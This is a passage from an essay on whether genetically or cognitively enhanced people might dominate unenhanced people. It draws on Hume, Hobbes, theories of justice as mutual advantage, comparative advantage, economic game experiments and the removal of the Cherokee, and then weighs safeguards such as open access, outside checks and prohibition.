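Across these studies, penalties had a larger and more reliable effect on behaviour than power itself. The number plate rule cut diplomats' parking offences by 98 per cent, while giving people power in the laboratory had almost no average effect on their kindness. The comparison is rough, because it is much easier to stop someone parking illegally than to make them generous. Still, most of the misconduct among real officials could have come from people whose motives never changed.

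These studies can't rule out a slower or deeper change. A student who leads a group for an hour soon loses that power, and even a mayor in his second term knows that he will need friends when he leaves office. Enhanced people would keep their abilities for life, and no election could take that advantage away. Those selected as embryos would have no memory of being without it.

Lifelong high ability could make enhanced people better or worse than today's officials. If behaviour depends on feeling powerful, as Wei and Jiao found, someone who has always been very able may not see her ability as special, especially if she grew up among equals. She might never feel the excitement of a new manager who can suddenly give orders. But a person who has been right in nearly every argument since childhood could form a habit of overruling people, and nobody has tested this with an experiment lasting 30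 years.

Keltner and his colleagues define power in terms of control over things that other people need, so ability alone doesn't give a person power. A brilliant woman who works alone on the mathematics of knots has hardly any. She would gain some if she ran a hospital or owned a company that everyone depended on. The evidence on power therefore applies only to enhanced people who gain control over others' money, work or safety.

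Laboratory leaders know they got their power by luck, but enhanced people would get theirs through ability and could easily believe they deserved it, which is a further reason for concern. In *Hardnose the Dictator*, Todd Cherry, Peter Frykblom and Jason Shogren (2002) let students share either $10 or $40 with an anonymous stranger. Between 15 and 19 per cent of students kept all of the money when the researchers had simply given it to them, compared with between 70 and 79 per cent when they had earned it by answering questions from a business school entrance exam.

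Keeping money that one has earned is not corrupt, and the stakes were a few dollars rather than a country's wealth. But the exam questions were much like those in an intelligence test. An enhanced person would do well on such tests all her life, and might sincerely believe that she had earned her salary, position and influence and had no duty to share them, although her parents had bought much of the ability that won them.

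## Would enhanced people gain by dominating others, and what could stop them?

Self-interest might restrain enhanced people even if they felt no duty to share what they had. Most people are polite to a neighbour who could make their life miserable, and to a plumber they will need again. Enhanced people would have similar reasons to treat others well as long as others could hurt them or had something to offer.

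### What the strong owe to people who can't hit back

In his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined a species that lived among us and could reason, but was so much weaker in body and mind that it could never make us feel its resentment. He thought our humanity would oblige us to give these creatures "gentle usage", but justice would not restrain us. They couldn't own anything, because they would have to hand over whatever we wanted. Like Pettit's slave with a gentle master, they would depend entirely on our kindness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes justice as something people can demand, whereas they have to beg for charity.

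Hume thought that rules of property exist because they are useful to people who can help or harm one another. He placed animals in the same position as his imaginary creatures, which were too weak to resist humans. He said Europeans had been tempted to see American Indians the same way, and had abandoned justice and even humanity in dealing with them. On this account, Europeans' belief in their own superiority could do this damage even if they were less superior than they believed.

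He was more hopeful about women. Men acting together were strong enough to subjugate women everywhere, but he thought women could usually break this alliance by winning over individual men. Family ties might protect unenhanced people in the same way. The first enhanced children will have unenhanced parents, and many will have unenhanced siblings and spouses.

A century earlier, Hobbes had assumed in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are roughly equal, since the weakest person can kill the strongest by plotting secretly or joining forces with others. Leaving aside science, which few people had, he thought minds were even more equal than bodies, because prudence comes from experience and everyone gains experience at the same rate. Enhancement would undermine the claim about minds, since someone who learned in a week what takes others a year would soon be far more prudent. The claim about bodies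 would hold for longer, because enhanced people would still have to sleep and would probably eat food cooked by others, so weaker people would have chances to kill them.

Hobbes thought that two people who want the same thing and are equally able to get it become enemies, and that each has reason to attack before the other does. He argued that peace requires a government strong enough to frighten them both. Rough equality gives everyone a reason to accept such a government, but people who were much stronger than everyone else might not think they needed one.

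### Justice as a bargain

Agar's worry about moralities based on agreement applies most directly to theories that ground justice in mutual advantage. Under these theories, a person may have no claim to justice if including her burdens the others more than it benefits them. Sugden, an economist in this tradition, notes that the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf counts Hume among its greatest theorists.

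*Sharing with the vulnerable?* (Eriksson, 2022) describes two ways this can happen. Someone may need more from shared resources than she can contribute, or she may be unable to threaten or inconvenience anyone, so nobody gains by not harming her. David Gauthier, a leading modern defender of the bargaining view, accepted that it leaves out animals, children, severely disabled people and future generations, according to a passage quoted in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* (Van Schoelandt, 2022).

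Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, replied that the critics assume only contributors can receive a share. In his book *Strategic Justice* (2019), he described a repeated game in which chance decides who produces a good in each round, and the producer offers some of it to a partner. An active partner who dislikes the offer can destroy the good, but an inactive partner can do nothing. Because everyone is sometimes inactive, everyone does better if producers always share equally. Players enforce this rule by refusing to share with anyone who has broken it.

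Eriksson objects that this argument protects only people whose position others could end up in. Healthy workers have a selfish reason to support sick pay, because they could fall ill tomorrow. But once workers can identify the people who will never produce anything, they do better by excluding those people. Enhanced people could fall ill too, so they would have reason to support help for the sick. But a woman whose parents selected her as an embryo knows that she will never become unenhanced, so the argument gives her no reason to protect unenhanced people as such.

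Van Schoelandt concedes that justice as mutual advantage can't guarantee protection for the vulnerable, but suggests that such a guarantee may be too much to ask of any conception of justice. That is a reasonable defence if the theory is meant to explain which rules people will keep. The theory is much less satisfactory as an account of what people owe each other, because it implies that a person could lose rights merely because his neighbours became more intelligent.

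Theories that base rights on each person's own interests avoid this result. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that someone has a right when some part of their wellbeing is a sufficient reason to place others under a duty. A man's interest in not losing his home is equally strong whether his neighbours have IQs of 100 or 150, and he doesn't have to be useful or dangerous to have the right. But such theories give enhanced people no selfish reason to respect his rights, so it still matters how often self-interest would lead them to do so.

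### When trade protects the weaker side

People can gain from trading with someone who is worse than they are at everything. Suppose an enhanced worker can write 20 computer programs or cook 10 meals in an hour, while an unenhanced worker can write one program or cook two meals. The enhanced worker is 20 times as fast at programming but only five times as fast at cooking, so she can gain by writing programs and trading some of them for the other worker's meals.

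But each meal she cooks takes six minutes, in which she could have written two programs. If she buys the meal for one program, she gains a program. The unenhanced worker gains too, because in an hour he could write only one program, but in that time he could cook two meals instead and sell them for two programs. Any price between half a program and two programs per meal leaves both of them better off. This principle is called comparative advantage. The economist David Ricardo made it famous in 1817 with an example about English cloth and Portuguese wine.

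The gains from trade disappear if dealing with the other person takes too much time. At one program per meal, the enhanced worker saves three minutes on each meal. If she spends four minutes explaining the order and correcting mistakes, she is better off cooking for herself. Even at the lowest price the cook would accept, she saves only four and a half minutes. The faster enhanced people worked compared with everyone else, the more work they would lose to such delays.

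Trade also doesn't guarantee that the weaker side can live on what it earns. In an eight-hour day, the cook makes 16 meals and trades them for 16 programs. Suppose his rent, ingredients and other needs cost 12 programs. If enhanced people's businesses bid up the price of land until those needs cost 20, he can no longer support himself, although he still earns more by trading than he would by programming.

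Something like this happened to horses. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark notes that Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. There was always some wage at which a horse was worth employing, but by then that wage no longer covered its feed. Unenhanced people would have protections that horses lacked, because people can own land and shares and vote for pensions. Those protections come from property law and elections, not from trade.

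The greatest danger arises when taking pays better than trading. Suppose an enhanced employer buys all 16 of the cook's meals for her staff, which leaves her 16 programs a day better off than if she cooked them. His land would be worth 30 programs a day to her, and driving him off it and guarding it would cost five. She would gain 25 by seizing the land, so trade alone doesn't protect him. In general, seizure pays if

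*V* − *C* − *pL* > *T*

where *V* is the value of what she takes, *C* is the cost of using force, *p* is the chance of punishment, *L* is what punishment would cost her, and *T* is the gain from trade that she gives up. A 10 per cent chance of losing 100 programs a day would reduce the gain from seizure to 15, which is less than she makes by trading.

Stealing labour can also benefit the thief. If she forced the cook to work and let him keep only three of his 16 meals, the other 13 would save her 26 programs' worth of cooking time, 10 more than she gains by trading with him. She would therefore gain more from slavery than from trade if she lost fewer than 10 programs a day to guarding him. His usefulness protects him from being driven away or killed, but not from being enslaved.

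The history of the Cherokee in Georgia shows that trade may give a weaker group little protection. The Cherokee farmed, traded with settlers and published their own newspaper, but the settlers wanted their land and could do without their trade. After prospectors found gold in the area in the late 1820s, Georgia distributed Cherokee land to white settlers by lottery. In 1838 American soldiers began forcing about 16,000 Cherokee to move west, and perhaps 4,000 died.

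### Laboratory games between unequal players

*Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos, 2019) tested how people of different ability treat each other when both can gain from cooperation. The economists gave participants a reasoning test and separated them into higher- and lower-scoring groups without telling them why. Pairs within each group then played a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

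In each round, players earned 48 points each if both cooperated and 25 each if both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheater earned 50 and the cooperator 12. In the main version, there was a three in four chance of another round with the same partner, so a pair played four rounds on average. A player who cheated from the first round, and whose partner cheated from the second, could expect 50 + 3 × 25 = 125 points. Two players who always cooperated could expect 4 × 48 = 192 each.

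The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups began with similar rates of cooperation. Cooperation then rose to nearly 100 per cent in the higher-scoring groups and fell in the others. When a game was likely to end sooner, the difference disappeared. The more able players apparently cooperated more because they were better at seeing when it would benefit them, not because they were kinder. Enhanced people might therefore cooperate reliably with anyone they expected to deal with again, but treat everyone else no better than unenhanced people would.

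In *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2022), the same economists compared groups separated by score with mixed groups. Lower scorers earned clearly more in mixed groups, while higher scorers earned somewhat less. The gains exceeded the losses, so mixing raised total earnings. But higher scorers became less forgiving when they played with lower scorers, who made more mistakes in carrying out their strategies. That may have been sensible if they couldn't tell mistakes from betrayals.

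By these results, able people have a small selfish reason to associate mainly with each other, even though society as a whole gains if they mix with everyone else. If enhanced people chose their own schools and business partners, they might therefore separate from others without wanting to harm them.

The players in those experiments didn't know each other's scores. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Marco Lambrecht and the same three economists studied what happens when players do know. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell markedly, because more able players cooperated less once they learned that their partner had a lower score. This is a poor way to exploit the partner, because when a pair goes from cooperating to cheating, each player's earnings fall from 48 points a round to 25.

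Lambrecht and colleagues also used a game in which both players gain by choosing the same option, but they prefer different options. When the stakes were very unequal, lower scorers who knew the scores tended at first to let higher scorers have their way, but did so less as they gained experience. Unenhanced people might likewise defer to enhanced people at first and stop when they saw what they were losing, provided they could still refuse.

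There are two reasons not to rely heavily on these games. First, the gaps in ability were modest. Dividing the whole population at its median produces halves that differ by about 24 IQ points on average, and volunteers for laboratory studies usually vary less than the population. More importantly, both players had the same moves and could punish each other equally. The experiments therefore show what happens when people of unequal ability have equal power, which Hume thought justice required.

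Simpler experiments come closer to testing what happens when one side can't retaliate. In an ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, found that people offered about 40 per cent of the money on average. In a dictator game, the other person can't refuse. Christoph Engel (2011), in *Dictator Games*, found the average gift across hundreds of experimental treatments was about 28 per cent, and about 36 per cent of people gave nothing.

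People thus gave less when recipients could not refuse, but they did not stop giving. The recipients got something like Hume's "gentle usage", but how much they got depended on who they happened to be paired with. The stakes in these games are usually small, and a person who gives away a few pounds might be less generous with a house.

### Gaps, alliances and speed

A sharp gap in ability would make domination easier to organise, because it would be obvious who belonged to which side. If ability varied continuously, a group that wanted to rule would have to decide where to draw the line, and people just above it would have friends and relatives just below. They might also fear that the line would later be moved above them.

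A small enhanced group could fill most of the positions that require very high ability. If 1 per cent of people gained 30 IQ points and the spread within each group stayed the same, the enhanced group would make up about 54 per cent of everyone with an IQ above 145 and 88 per cent of everyone above 160. With a gain of 7 points, it would make up only about 4 per cent of those above 145. The larger gain would make it harder for a government or company to find equally able people outside the group to check its work.

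*HIA and X-risk part 2* warns that an early group of enhanced people might become too cohesive, with members entering the same field and expressing the same views, and that society might trust them too much. The essay raises this as a possible danger for artificial intelligence research and doesn't predict oppression, but such a group could also dominate others. The games make this worry more serious because the more able groups learned to cooperate almost perfectly, and cooperation within a group can harm people outside it, as when companies secretly agree to keep wages low.

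However, intelligence gives people no particular reason to be loyal to other intelligent people. An enhanced engineer in Shanghai and one in Chicago would have different governments, employers and families. But enhanced people could become loyal to one another if they went to separate schools, married among themselves or were persecuted.

Rivalry within a ruling group can help outsiders. In 1867 British Conservatives and Liberals, competing for advantage, passed a reform that roughly doubled the electorate and gave many working men the vote. But rivals can also agree at other people's expense. At the Berlin Conference of 1884 and 1885, fourteen governments settled rules for claiming African territory without inviting any African rulers. The British working men lived in the country where the parties were competing, and could help whichever party won their support. Unenhanced people would gain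 from rivalry among enhanced people only if they still had votes, money or labour that the rivals wanted.

An elite could also gain power legally. Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues, in *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, consider the worry that an enhanced group would be better at lobbying and persuasion, and so tilt politics in its own favour. They reply that better-informed citizens may also be more tolerant and cooperative, and that a group campaigning for sound economic or environmental policy often benefits everyone. This reply is convincing where interests overlap, as they do over clean air, but less so on inheritance tax or school admissions, where one family gains at another's expense.

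Rapid change would make all of this harder to manage. *HIA and X-risk part 2* notes that societies' ways of regulating dangerous activities are adapted to present conditions, and that a fast shift could disrupt them. Embryo selection would leave time to adapt, because a child born next year won't run a company or a ministry for decades, but an implant that made adults much more intelligent within months would not leave that time. Fast change would also worsen Hobbes's problem, since people who expected to be helpless in five years would have a reason to attack now. Slow change is dangerous too, because each step may look too small to resist.

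### Safeguards and their weak points

Open access would prevent a small group from keeping enhancement for itself. *HIA and X-risk part 2* assumes enhancement will be generally available, because restricting it to chosen people looks impractical and ethically fraught. Bailey expects pills and injections to reach nearly everyone who wants them, and thinks genetic engineering will mostly give children genes that other children already have.

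But access to embryo selection or editing would come too late for everyone already born. Suppose every child born after a certain date were enhanced, the number of births stayed constant and everyone lived to 80. Enhanced people would become a majority of adults only after 49 years. Until then, unenhanced adults could outvote them, which is some protection for those alive now. After that, unenhanced people would be an ageing minority.

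Some parents would also refuse enhancement. Bailey warns that if enhancement made people more productive, voters would be tempted to impose it on everyone. *The principle of genomic liberty*, an essay proposing legal protection for parents' genetic choices, therefore includes a very strong right not to intervene at all. This would protect people who believe, for example, that discarding embryos is wrong. With such a right, open access can't guarantee that everyone will be enhanced.

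The availability of enhancement might even reduce sympathy for unenhanced people. The philosopher Michael Sandel fears that successful people will blame others for failing to enhance themselves, and will stop supporting the welfare state. Jefferson and colleagues answer that a person isn't responsible for what her parents did or couldn't afford. But they think it would be fair to hold adults partly responsible if they turned down a safe enhancement for no good reason.

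Rights that don't depend on ability would help both those who refused enhancement and those who never had the chance. The main objection is that a right does little good if nobody will enforce it. In 1832 the United States Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia ignored the ruling, President Andrew Jackson's government didn't enforce it, and the removal of the Cherokee went ahead six years later.

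Outside checks raise the chance of punishment, *p* in the formula for seizure. Audits and elections have reduced misconduct by officials in Brazil, which is good evidence that such checks work on people of ordinary ability. They may work less well on people whose reasoning auditors can't follow. Jefferson and colleagues note that voters would need considerable intelligence to watch an enhanced leader for signs of corruption. This is one reason they would prefer enhancement to spread through the electorate rather than go only to politicians.

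Checking an answer is sometimes far easier than finding it. It takes a while to discover which two numbers multiply to make 8,633, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 does. Voters could therefore ask enhanced officials for results that ordinary people can test, such as a bridge that stands up or accounts that balance. Many political claims, such as whether a complicated tax law is fair, can't be tested so simply. Unenhanced people could hire enhanced experts to examine the law, as a defendant hires a lawyer who knows more law than he does, but this works only if the experts aren't colluding with the officials.

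Moral enhancement, which Persson and Savulescu think is urgent, would aim to change people's motives for dominating others instead of their opportunities to do so. Bailey hopes people will choose to become more empathetic because empathy makes them better at working together. But no working method exists, and one could strengthen the wrong kind of goodness. Jefferson and colleagues mention a study by Carsten De Dreu and others which suggested that oxytocin increases trust only towards members of one's own group. Later work has cast doubt on whether oxytocin increases trust at all, but a treatment that increased trust only within a group would be dangerous for an enhanced elite to take, because its members would become more loyal to one another without becoming kinder to anyone else.

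Prohibition would remove the danger completely if everyone obeyed it. Annas and his colleagues want a treaty that would ban edited babies worldwide. Governments already forbid many dangerous things with some success, and even an imperfect ban could keep the number of enhanced people small. But a small number might be the worst outcome. If only people rich enough to travel or willing to break the law had enhanced children, those children would be secretive and well connected. Jefferson and colleagues suggest that some people would enhance themselves covertly under a ban, and that governments might find it easier to prevent misuse if they allowed some enhancement openly.

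Secret gene editing has already happened on a tiny scale. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Other scientists condemned him, and few people seem to have tried to copy him, so the case also shows that prohibition can deter. The temptation to copy him would be greater if the method were safe and could add 30 IQ points.

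Governments could instead ban only the most dangerous choices. *The principle of genomic liberty* would allow a ban on choices that do extreme harm to other citizens. Its example is making a child as disagreeable as one person in a billion and as unconscientious as one in 600. It would protect parents who wanted a child as disagreeable as one person in 40 and as unconscientious as one in six. A rule like this might prevent the birth of a few extremely ruthless people, but it wouldn't prevent domination by a large group of pleasant, highly intelligent people, because no single child's high intelligence does extreme harm to anyone.

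Embryo selection would be especially hard to ban because a selected child has only gene variants that her parents could have passed on by chance, whereas an edited child may carry DNA changes that neither parent has.
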